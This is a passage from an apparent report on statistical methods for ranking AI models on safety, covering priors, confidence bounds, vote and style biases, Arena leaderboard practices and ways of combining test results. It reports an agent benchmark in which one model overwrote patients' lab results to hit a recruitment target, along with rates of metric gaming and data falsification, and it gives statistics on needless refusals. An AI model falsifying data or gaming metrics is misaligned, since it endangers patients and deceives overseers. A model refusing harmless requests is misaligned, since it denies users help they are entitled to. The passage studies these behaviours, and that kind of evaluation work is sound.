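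Shrinking each model towards its developer's average avoids giving every new model the same middling score, but it lets the developer's reputation affect the result. Suppose two new models each win 12 of 20 votes against an average opponent. The first developer's earlier models have an average strength of 1, and the second's have an average of −0.5. The prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 around each average. The shrunk strengths are then 0.68 and 0, a gap of 118 Elo points that is due entirely to the developers' earlier models.

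A developer's models often share training methods and safety filters, so its record may still help predict how a new model will behave. Using that record is harder to justify in a published ranking, where readers expect the score to reflect tests of the model itself. A ranking that uses it would also be slow to show that a careful developer had released its first dangerous model, which may be when a safety ranking matters most.

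### Cautious bounds, minimum votes and withheld ranks

Rankers can avoid rewarding thin evidence without choosing a prior. One method ranks models by a cautious bound, such as the lower end of each strength's 95% confidence interval. For the ordinary fit of the running example, with D fixed at 0, the bounds are:

| Model | Strength | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2.60 | 1.99 |
| A | 2.20 | 1.74 |
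| C | 3.30 | 0.82 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

B comes first and C drops to third. If C kept winning two out of three votes against B, it would take first place after 15 votes under this rule, and after six under the prior with a standard deviation of 1. Even 15 votes are weak evidence, because when two models are equally good, one or the other wins at least 10 of 15 votes about 30% of the time.

For failure rates, the cautious bound is the upper limit. This limit is 1.3% for the model with two failures in 500 tests and 5.8% for the one with none in 50, so the first model ranks ahead. Ranking this way rewards developers for allowing more testing, whereas shrinkage towards an average can reward the developer of a poor model for avoiding it. However, a good model from a small developer may rank low only because nobody has paid for enough tests.

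Hariri and colleagues included lower bounds among the 72 ranking methods they compared. On three of the four mathematics tests, ranking by the lower bound from a Rasch model was the most consistent method, meaning that its rankings from a single run best matched its own ranking from all 80 runs. However, it was not the closest to the ranking by average accuracy. A lower bound can therefore give consistent rankings while measuring something slightly different from the average.

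Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, keeps a model off the leaderboard until its rating stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. For models tested before their public release, Arena previously waited for 2,000 votes.

At 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, the 95% margin of error is about ±22 Elo points. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 would move such a model's score only 0.4% of the way to the average. The threshold therefore makes a wide prior largely unnecessary, though it doesn't ensure enough data to distinguish models that are only a few points apart.

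Collecting more votes does not remove every kind of error. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) simulates a new model whose votes come from contests with unrelated opponents, then uses an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to predict the model's win rate against the version it replaces.

| Votes for the new model | Typical error, votes against unrelated opponents | Typical error, votes against the old version |
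|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 300 | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 3,000 | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |

In this simulation, contests between closely related models are more lopsided than Bradley-Terry predicts, so when a model faces unrelated opponents, about 2.5 points of the error remain no matter how many votes are collected. Comparing two versions of a model directly is therefore a better way to find out whether an update made it safer.

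A single threshold also suits some tests better than others. When one model beats another 90% of the time, each vote provides about a third as much information about the gap between them as a vote between evenly matched models. For rare failures, even 1,000 tests may be too few. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000, and a model that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance.

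The most cautious option is to list the model with its results and number of tests, but not rank it until there is enough data. This avoids guessing, but readers may take a missing rank as neutral even when the few available results are alarming. Publishing the failures themselves would reduce that risk.

Arena tests some models anonymously before release. Since September 2025, it has marked these models' scores as "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after the release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. When Arena changed how it filters votes in January 2026, it also warned in the log that scores might change more for models with fewer votes.

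Once a model is listed, Arena orders it by its estimated score, not by a cautious bound, and shows the range of possible ranks beside it. Hays and colleagues describe the fit behind those scores as plain maximum likelihood, which has no prior. LMArena doesn't mention a prior in its description of its Arena-Rank software. Arena has also published an extended version of its score that penalizes large strengths to prevent overfitting, but that doesn't show that the public leaderboard uses that version. For its agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, Arena published 95% intervals but stated no prior or minimum number of sessions.

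Some other rankings do shrink their estimates, including *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, and HUMAINE shrinks its rater-group adjustments. Anyone who wants to try several priors on the same results can use *Scorio.jl*, a software package by Hariri, Hinczewski and Chaudhary (2026) that makes the choice of prior explicit. In their simulations, the choice of ranking method mattered most when there were few trials.

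For a safety ranking, requiring a minimum amount of data and ranking models by a cautious bound seems easier to defend than using shrinkage alone, because wrongly placing a dangerous model first is usually worse than delaying a safe one for more tests. Shrinkage is better suited to predicting how a model will perform, or estimating its results in small categories where a minimum is impractical. Anyone who ranks models using a prior should publish its width and say whether a wider or narrower one would change which model comes first.

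## Correcting for how votes and match-ups were collected

Shrinkage reduces the effect of chance on a ranking, but it can't correct systematic errors in the votes. These errors may come from the question voters answered, how the replies looked, or how the platform chose each model's opponents.

### The question voters answer

Voters can rank models in nearly opposite orders depending on whether they are asked which reply is better or which is safer. Suppose three models each receive 80 harmless prompts and 20 dangerous ones. Model K answers everything, model G refuses only the dangerous prompts, and model R refuses everything. Voters asked for the better reply prefer any answer to a refusal, so they rank K first, G second and R last. Voters asked for the safer reply object only to answers to dangerous prompts and call everything else a tie, so they rank G and R equally, above K.

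| Contest | "Which is better?" | "Which is safer?" |
|---|---|---|
| K against G | K wins 20, 80 ties | G wins 20, 80 ties |
| G against R | G wins 80, 20 ties | 100 ties |
| K against R | K wins 100 | R wins 20, 80 ties |

On the first question, K ranks above G, and G's 20 proper refusals count against it. On the second, G ties with R, even though R is useless. If G answered even one dangerous prompt, R would rank first alone on the second question.

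A ranker can avoid this by asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately and keeping the answers apart. In 2022, the AI company Anthropic collected separate human judgements of the two to train an assistant. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites that work for the trade-off between them.

### How users vote on refusals

Chatbot Arena users vote for the reply they prefer, and their votes resemble the first column of the table. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied 49,938 comparisons in which a user sent one prompt and voted on two replies. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which matched his labels on 88% of the replies held back for testing. The classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or morality, from technical refusals, such as a model's statement that it has no live data.

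Ethical refusals won 8% of their votes, compared with 36% for ordinary replies and 16% for technical refusals. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary replies.

How much refusals affect a ranking depends on how many of the prompts lead models to refuse. If ties count as half-wins, an ethical refusal scores 28.5% and an ordinary reply 51.5%. Only 2.7% of the replies were ethical refusals. A model that refused three more prompts in every hundred than its rival would lose about five Elo points. If it refused half the prompts, as a careful model might on a test full of dangerous requests, it would lose about 80.

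Many of these refusals were probably needless. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the refused prompts, and the rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of votes and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Users were somewhat more forgiving of refusals when the request was plainly bad, but even those refusals lost about four times as often as they won.

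Kireyev points out that Pasch's study makes no causal adjustment. Both replies in a vote answer the same prompt, and Pasch controlled for which model wrote each reply, but refusals may differ from other replies in ways he didn't measure. Kireyev instead compared near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. He had enough data to do this for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

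Preference votes can even favor false answers over refusals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more satisfied with answers the AI had made up than with refusals. Explaining an occasional refusal made it more acceptable, but people who received explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than people who received no refusals.

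### AI judges as voters

Replacing users with AI judges changes how much a refusal counts against a model. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), two AI models voted on the same pairs of replies that users had voted on. The table gives the results for ethical refusals, and its last column counts ties as half-wins.

| Voter | Wins | Losses | Ties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
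| Users | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 34.5% |

GPT-4o gave ethical refusals almost four times as many wins as users did, but much of the difference arose because it declared fewer ties. The scores in the last column are closer together. After controlling for length and the type of reply the opponent gave, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 23 when Llama judged and 12 when GPT-4o judged.

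GPT-4o penalised technical refusals about as much as users did, and Llama penalised them more, so the judges weren't simply more tolerant of unhelpful replies. Pasch suggests that developers train these models to treat caution as good behaviour, so they favour it in other models' replies. He didn't test that explanation or establish which refusals were right. A ranking based on GPT-4o's votes would favour cautious models more than one based on users' votes, whether or not their caution was justified.

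An AI judge can also mislabel some models' replies more than others'. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models handle biology research prompts, used a panel of three judges in one of its checks. One judge, Palmyra X5, labelled 58.1% of 2,298 replies "non-responsive", compared with 17.3% and 10.5% for the other two. The researchers read the affected replies and found long technical answers from Mistral, Nova Pro and DeepSeek R1. The error mostly did not affect Anthropic's models, because a filter in Anthropic's own service had blocked most of the replies that counted as refusals, so no judge saw them. If Palmyra had been the only judge, the ranking would have credited three models with refusals they never made. Rankers can catch such errors by reading a sample of replies from each model.

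### Adding position and style to the Bradley-Terry fit

Voters may also favour the reply on the left, the longer reply or the one with more bold text. A ranker can estimate these tendencies along with the models' strengths θ by extending the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that i beats j = θ_i − θ_j + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

Each Δ measures one difference between the two replies, such as the difference in length divided by its usual spread. For position, Δ is 1 if model i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Each γ is the weight that best fits the votes. The ranking then uses only the models' strengths.

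For example, suppose X beats Y in 60% of votes, a lead of about 70 Elo points. X's replies average one standard deviation more bold text than Y's, and according to the fit, that difference raises the odds of winning by 19%. This adds ln(1.19), or 0.17, to the log-odds, which accounts for 30 points of the lead, so X's adjusted lead is about 40 points.

The fit can separate style from strength only because a model's style varies from reply to reply. If each model always used its own fixed amount of bold text, it would be impossible to tell from the votes whether voters liked the bold text or the models that used it.

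Arena added terms of this kind in May 2026. Since March, it had been turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into contests between two randomly chosen models. Arena began counting those votes on 12 May and planned to add the earlier ones over the following month. The new votes come from longer, harder conversations that involve more programming. None of them are ties, because Arena discards a vote if the user skips it.

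Arena found that users casting these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same developer as the one they had already been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

If the platform assigns sides at random, a preference for the left mostly cancels out, but the developer advantage remains. If that advantage were 35 Elo points, a developer whose models supplied the earlier turns in 40% of these chats would gain about 14 points on average in the new votes, while one with a 2% share would gain less than one point. Without the correction, developers would rise in the ranking because their models were already popular. Arena's announcement doesn't give the size of either bias, so readers can't tell how much the correction changed the ranking.

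Arena can also change which votes count. On four leaderboards in July 2026, it limited the scores of one model, Claude Fable 5, to votes cast since 1 July, and gave no reason in its log.

### Whether style is a bias

Votes on Compar:IA, the French government's arena, show how much a style correction can matter. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models, excluding ties. When they fitted five kinds of formatting together, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text went with 19.0% higher odds of winning. The same increase went with 9.1% higher odds for headings, 6.6% for lists and 3.5% for emoji, while code blocks had no clear effect.

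These features tend to appear together, so their separate weights are unreliable. The figure for bold text was 27.0% when the researchers fitted it alone, but 11.0% when they also included length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. Varied vocabulary then had a larger effect, at 16.8%.

With all these corrections, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. The live leaderboard, which corrects for length and formatting by default, showed equally large shifts on 27 July 2026:

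| Model | Rank without style correction | Rank with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

One objection to correcting for style is that style is part of what people value. Headings can make a long answer easier to use, and a longer answer may be more complete. If better models also format their answers better, the correction removes some of their real advantage. Zilinskas and colleagues found that models that used more formatting tended to have higher uncorrected ratings (a correlation of 0.60). This could be because formatting itself raises ratings or because better models use more of it.

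Voters may be rewarding the appearance of quality. In the formatting analysis, more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning in conversations with a single user message, but only 7.4% higher odds in longer conversations. People may rely less on appearance once they have engaged with an answer. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may have differed in other ways.

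Tests of ability don't show whether formatting is mere decoration. If it were, correcting for it should bring the ranking closer to results on those tests. But the ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, fell from 0.717 to 0.703 after the formatting correction and to 0.635 after the full one. The formatting correction also lowered the correlation with six other benchmarks, though every difference could be due to chance. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, and say that only an experiment that changed the style while keeping the content fixed could separate the two explanations.

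The case for correcting for some features is stronger with safety votes. Instructions for making a poison are just as dangerous in plain text, so a correction for bold text or position should remove little that matters. Length is harder to correct for. Pasch found in a study of users' votes that a refusal one standard deviation longer than average won nine percentage points more often. But a longer refusal may explain the danger or suggest somewhere to get help, which can make it a safer reply to someone in distress, and a length correction could erase that difference.

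### Private tests, unequal sampling and removed models

The platform also decides which models to test, how often to show them and when to retire them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined these choices using data on two million Chatbot Arena match-ups, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of its authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

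"The Leaderboard Illusion" is best known for finding that Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models anonymously and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had ten over three months, and academic labs had none.

Even when variants of a model are identical, one can get a top score by luck, as in the simulations by Hays and colleagues. In the paper's test on the real leaderboard, two copies of the same model submitted under different names scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

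Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies' scores was noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But the critics' argument depends on this noise, because a developer that can choose between two scores will publish the higher one.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer could gain. The paper's figures conflict. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena objected that the simulations behind these figures assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to shrink towards zero as new votes arrived.

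A rough calculation gives a result close to Arena's figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents, each score has a standard error of about six points, and the highest of 50 identical variants would be about 14 points too high on average. With 1,000 votes each, the highest of 27 would be about 22 points too high. Errors of this size are enough to change rankings near the top, but they are far smaller than 100 points.

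If the variants really differ, the developer also gains by choosing the one that voters like most. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but the chosen model may suit Arena's voters better than other users. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made clear that its ranked version of Llama 4 Maverick was customised for human preference. LMArena then added the public version and tightened its rules. The incentive is worse for safety because voters dislike refusals, so a developer that picks the most popular of 27 variants may end up with one that refuses too little.

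Arena first responded to the paper by saying that it published scores only for publicly released models. Willison objected that this missed the main point, since developers could still choose which model to release after seeing the private scores. In a fuller reply, Arena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It also promised to mark retired models clearly.

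Arena also sampled models unevenly. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller developer, was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Google and OpenAI together received an estimated 39.6% of the data, compared with 29.7% for 83 models with downloadable weights and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models. Arena objected that open models had 40.9%, but most of that disagreement is about which models count as open, because the paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%.

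More arena data could help a developer train for the leaderboard. When the researchers raised the share of arena data in a small model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on 500 arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena noted that an AI judge had scored the responses to those prompts, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

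Finally, Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. Retiring a model can distort its rating if the prompts change afterwards. The researchers simulated four models on two kinds of task and shifted the mix from one kind to the other halfway through. Removing one model at the halfway point changed the order of the others, although their abilities stayed the same. In a safety ranking, a model retired before testers began using a new type of attack would keep a score that might no longer be accurate.

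### When preferences form a cycle

Even when votes are honest, the winner can depend on which pairs the platform chose to compare. For example, model A might beat B, B might beat C, and C might beat A, each 60% of the time. Such a cycle can arise when models have different weaknesses. One might be safest on violence, another on fraud and the third on self-harm.

If the platform samples each pair equally often, every model wins half of its votes and Bradley-Terry ties all three. Now suppose it collects 1,000 votes on A against B but only 100 on each of the other pairs. A wins 640 of its 1,100 votes, B wins 460 of 1,100, and C wins 100 of 200. The best-fitting strengths put A 30 Elo points above C, and C 30 points above B. Collecting the extra votes on a different pair changes the winner:

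| Pair with 1,000 votes | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| A against B | A, C, B |
| B against C | B, A, C |
| C against A | C, B, A |

A's 60-point lead over B is well outside the 95% margin of error of about 21 points, but that margin accounts only for chance in the votes, not for how the pairs were chosen. Arena's practice of showing strong models more often may therefore affect its ranking as well as its users' experience.

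Weighting the votes can undo the effect. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) describes a published version of Chatbot Arena's method that divides each vote's weight by the chance that the platform would pick that pair. In the example, each vote on A against B would count a tenth as much as the others, and the three models would tie again. This works only if the platform records those chances. Rankers can also publish the head-to-head results behind the scores so that any cycles are visible.

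### Rankings that leave out a large group of users

Equal sampling doesn't help when users want different things. In an example from Haghtalab and colleagues, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. Bradley-Terry puts a, b and c on top, as the majority does, so the top three are the models the minority likes least.

The researchers measure this problem with a property called local stability. A top-k list is locally stable if, for each model outside the list, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to every model on the list. For a top three, the limit is 33%. In the example, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, so the list is not locally stable.

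No method that uses only the totals for each pair can detect this. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population with the same head-to-head percentages, but in which every user's favourite is a, b or c, so the top three works well. Telling the two populations apart requires several votes from each user, and the personal rankings by Gârbacea and colleagues showed that few people vote often enough.

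The researchers' alternative therefore asks each sampled user for a series of comparisons. It chooses a group of models that suits many users, finds the users that group serves badly, and chooses a smaller group of models for them. It repeats this until few users are left out, then combines the groups into one list. Another procedure turns such lists into a full ranking.

In experiments with data derived from LMArena, the Bradley-Terry ranking could violate local stability, while the new method came much closer to satisfying it. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than those results, because it allows about 16/k of users to prefer a model outside the list. When k is 10, that limit exceeds 100% of users, so it rules nothing out. The method also assumes that each user ranks the models in a fixed order.

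Local stability is easier to justify for a list of recommended models than for a safety ranking. Moving model f up protects the 40% of users who prefer it if the top three models insult them, but it ranks an unsafe model highly if they prefer f because it helps with dangerous requests. Preference votes alone can't distinguish these cases, so whoever builds the ranking would need to ask those users why they chose f or test it for harmful replies.

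## Combining harms, tests and repeated runs into one safety score

A safety ranking usually covers several kinds of harm, often with a separate test for each, and testers may try the same request more than once. People who compile rankings commonly use one of five rules to combine the results into one score.

| Rule | Score | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | Average of the test results, with some tests counting more | High results on heavily weighted tests, which can offset low ones elsewhere |
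| Mean win rate | Share of rivals beaten on each test, averaged across tests | Beating many rivals, by any margin |
| Worst category | Lowest result in any category | Having no weak area |
| Severity threshold | Share of cases at or above a set severity | Avoiding serious failures, whatever the number of minor ones |
| Any of k attempts | Share of requests on which the model fails at least once in k tries | Behaving safely every time |

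### Weighting refusals against helpful answers

Suppose model R refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones. Model S refuses 92% and answers 95%. With equal weights, S leads by 93.5 to 84.5. If refusing harmful requests carries a weight of w, R leads when

99w + 70(1 − w) > 92w + 95(1 − w),

which is true once w exceeds 25/32, or about 78%.

The weight sets how many needless refusals count as much as one harmful reply. Given 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, R complies with seven fewer harmful requests than S but refuses 25 more harmless ones. At a weight of 78%, one harmful reply counts as much as about 3.6 needless refusals, so the two models score about the same. That ratio seems far too low for instructions for making a nerve agent and may be too high for mild insults, so a single weight for all harmful requests is hard to defend.

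The trade-off between needless refusals and dangerous replies also depends on how common harmful requests are. If they make up 1% of real traffic, choosing R over S causes about 354 needless refusals for each dangerous reply it prevents. A weight that seems reasonable for a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts may therefore be unreasonable for a product. Any index that credits both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, as the one from Artificial Analysis does, needs some weighting of the two.

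Even with equal weights, which model ranks safest can depend on the scale. Averaging log-odds instead of percentages puts R narrowly ahead, by 2.72 to 2.69, because cutting harmful compliance from 8% to 1% counts for more in log-odds.

Pooling all test cases into one pass rate weights each category by its number of cases, even if the ranker never chose any weights. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) describes a benchmark from Prolific with 904 scenarios, of which 239 test whether a model manipulates users and 75 test whether it withstands attacks such as jailbreaks. Manipulation therefore counts more than three times as much as withstanding attacks in the overall pass rate. The top three models each scored lowest on withstanding attacks, so weighting the six categories equally would lower their overall scores.

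### Worst categories

A worst-category rule scores each model by its lowest category result, so good results elsewhere can't make up for one dangerous weakness. S wins under this rule because its lower result is 92% and R's is 70%. MLCommons used a version of this rule in its early benchmark.

However, a model's worst-category score partly reflects bad luck. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 2% in each of seven categories, and testers use 100 prompts per category. Its worst measured failure rate will average about 4%. Adding categories or using fewer prompts in each would raise that figure even if the model stayed the same. Worst-category scores are therefore comparable only between models given the same tests, and small categories need extra prompts.

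### Severity thresholds

With an average severity score, many minor lapses can count as much as a few grave ones. Counting only lapses above a severity threshold excludes the minor ones but treats all the rest as equally bad. The *ODCV-Bench* leaderboard publishes both measures for AI agents.

The benchmark has 40 scenarios in which an agent's performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one scenario, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 patients so they would pass the check. Each scenario has two versions. One tells the agent to make sure it meets the target, and the other only creates pressure to meet it.

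A panel of AI judges scores each run from 0 to 5, and the median counts. A 2 means negligence, a 3 means gaming a metric, a 4 means falsifying data or something similarly severe, and a 5 covers systemic fraud or suppressing reports of physical harm. The misalignment rate is the share of runs that score at least 3. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, report results for 12 models, including these five:

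| Model | Misalignment rate | Rank by rate | Average severity | Rank by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 2 | 1.68 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 3 | 0.71 | 2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 4 | 0.92 | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 12 | 2.56 | 12 |

Both measures rank the same model safest and the same model least safe. Ten of the 66 pairs of models change order between the two measures, and eight of those pairs include Llama.

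In the published figures, 12 of Llama's 74 runs were misaligned. Even if all 12 scored 5, its other runs must have averaged at least 1.0 to produce an overall average of 1.68. GPT-5.5's runs that weren't misaligned can't have averaged more than about 0.1. A smaller share of Llama's runs were misaligned, but many of the rest were flawed. Under the rubric, those flaws could include careless mistakes or getting stuck while considering something unethical.

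Li and colleagues treat the misalignment rate as the main measure because it shows whether an agent crossed into active misconduct, and because it depends less on how each judge uses the scale. This measure suits someone worried about deception. A hospital might care more about average severity, since a negligent agent can also hurt patients. Llama's lead over GPT-5.5 on the misalignment rate is uncertain, with 95% intervals of 8% to 26% for Llama and 10% to 34% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's advantage on severity is clear, because the intervals don't overlap.

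The choice between a threshold and an average mattered less in Prolific's benchmark, where an AI judge scores each scenario from 1 to 5 and a 4 counts as a pass. The top seven of the 24 models keep their places under both measures. Grok 4.1 ranks eighth by pass rate but eleventh by average score. It passed about ten more of the 904 scenarios than the model ranked eleventh by pass rate, so chance could explain the difference.

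### Repeated attempts

A model's failure rate per attempt doesn't show how often it would fail if someone kept repeating a request. Suppose model M always complies with the same 10% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest. Model N has a 4% chance of complying with any harmful request, independently on each attempt. Over k attempts, N's chance of complying at least once is 1 − 0.96^k.

| Attempts per request | M fails at least once | N fails at least once |
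|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | 10% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 10% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 18.5% |
| 20 | 10% | 55.8% |

Model N is safer when people ask once, but model M is safer when an attacker can try three or more times. The right number of attempts to score, k, therefore depends on who is asking and whether the product blocks people after repeated refusals.

Real models tend to fall between these extremes. In Arena's test of agents, the failure rate rose from 15% in single runs to 28.8% when any failure across five runs was counted. If the runs had been independent, it would have risen to 56%.

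Tests that run each request once can't measure this. ODCV-Bench runs each version of a scenario once, but its two versions allow a rough comparison. GPT-5.5 failed both versions of six scenarios and one version of five others. Llama failed both versions of two scenarios and one version of eight others. If failing either version counts as failing the scenario, GPT-5.5 failed 27.5% of scenarios (11 of 40) and Llama failed 27.8% (10 of the 36 with two valid runs). Llama's lead disappears because it failed both versions of the same scenario less often.

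With more than k runs of a request, a ranker can use all of them. If c of n runs failed, the chance that k runs drawn at random include at least one failure is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. One failure in ten runs gives 50% for k = 5. Models need the same k for a fair comparison, because a model with more attempts has more chances to fail.

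Any-of-k scores also magnify judging errors. If a judge independently has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each safe reply, a safe model will appear to fail 9.6% of requests over five attempts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeated results can vary for reasons other than a model's willingness to comply. When the same online models were tested again, the verdicts changed on a median of 2.8% of items in one benchmark and 25% in another. The second benchmark scored replies by similarity to reference answers, so a small change in wording could reverse a verdict. Anyone who ranks models by an any-of-k rule should therefore have someone check the failures that appear in only one attempt.

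### Mean win rate and added rivals

The mean win rate is the share of rivals that a model beats on a test, averaged across all the tests. Its best-known use is in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a set of benchmarks from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. HELM is now partly of historical interest, since its documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, refers users to a maintenance mode policy.

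In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explain why they chose win rates for a set of capability tests. The tests used different metrics, such as exact matches and translation quality, and it is unclear what an average of these would mean. Win rates avoid that problem because they use only the order of the models on each test. Liang and colleagues acknowledge a drawback, which is that a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison.

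For example, suppose models E and F take five tests, and E beats F on three of them. E leads by 60% to 40%. Then a third model, H, joins:

| Tests | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | E | F | H |
| 4 and 5 | F | H | E |

Each model now has ten contests, two on each test. F wins seven and E wins six, so F leads with a win rate of 70% to E's 60%. The results between E and F haven't changed. Adding H put F ahead because F beat H on every test, while E lost to H on two.

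Arrow's theorem concerns failures like this one. Mean win rate violates the condition that the order of two models should depend only on how the tests order those two. Deciding each pair by majority satisfies it, since E beats F on three of the five tests whether or not H is included, but majorities can form a cycle.

Such reversals are common in practice. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 HELM MMLU subjects. Majority voting is reliable under some patterns of results. In one of them, the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Safety tests might fit this pattern if the line runs from the most permissive model to the strictest. Models at the strict end would score highest on a test of harmful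 requests, those at the permissive end on a test of harmless requests, and those somewhere in between on a test of balanced judgement.

In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found that removing a low-ranked model from HELM's results for 37 models could change which model ranked first. They also simulated other choices of tests by resampling HELM's 16 main ones. Neighbouring models at the top swapped places 22% of the time, or 14% when each underlying dataset counted separately. They recommend keeping scores for different abilities separate where possible.

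Mean win rate does make it harder for developers to push a model to the top by training it on the tests. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to train on to do this. On a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, a typical model needed 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the plain average and 12 under majority voting. A near-perfect score on a few tests can add a lot to an average, but it adds little to a win rate if the model was already beating most rivals on those tests.

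The calculation covers only training on the tests. A developer could also submit extra models designed to beat a particular rival on a few tests, as H beat E. Whoever compiles the ranking can prevent this by calculating win rates against a fixed set of reference models, though the choice of reference models will then affect the order.

### HELM Safety

HELM also has a safety leaderboard. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, combined five existing benchmarks and tested 24 models at launch. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam test responses to harmful prompts. BBQ tests for social bias, and XSTest includes safe prompts that a model might needlessly refuse. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published these scores, as percentages here, for six models in November 2025:

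| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 99 | 93 | 98 | 97 | 91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 87 |
| Grok 4 | 40 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 84 |

Each test has a weight of 20%, but HarmBench largely determines the means because its scores span 58 points, while no other test's scores span more than eight. Without HarmBench, GPT-5 and Claude would tie at 98.25, and Gemini would score 98.0.

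HELM Safety's version of HarmBench may also be easier than the original. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, HELM Safety sends each harmful request directly, whereas the original benchmark combines requests with 16 attack methods. A high HELM Safety score is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand a determined attacker.

Mean win rate weights all five tests equally but doesn't account for the size of each lead. Claude's two-point lead over GPT-5 on BBQ counts the same as its 27-point lead over Gemini on HarmBench.

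If ties count as half-wins, ranking the six models by mean win rate gives the same order as ranking them by mean score. Ranking them by their worst test score swaps only Gemini and Llama, whose HarmBench scores differ by one point.

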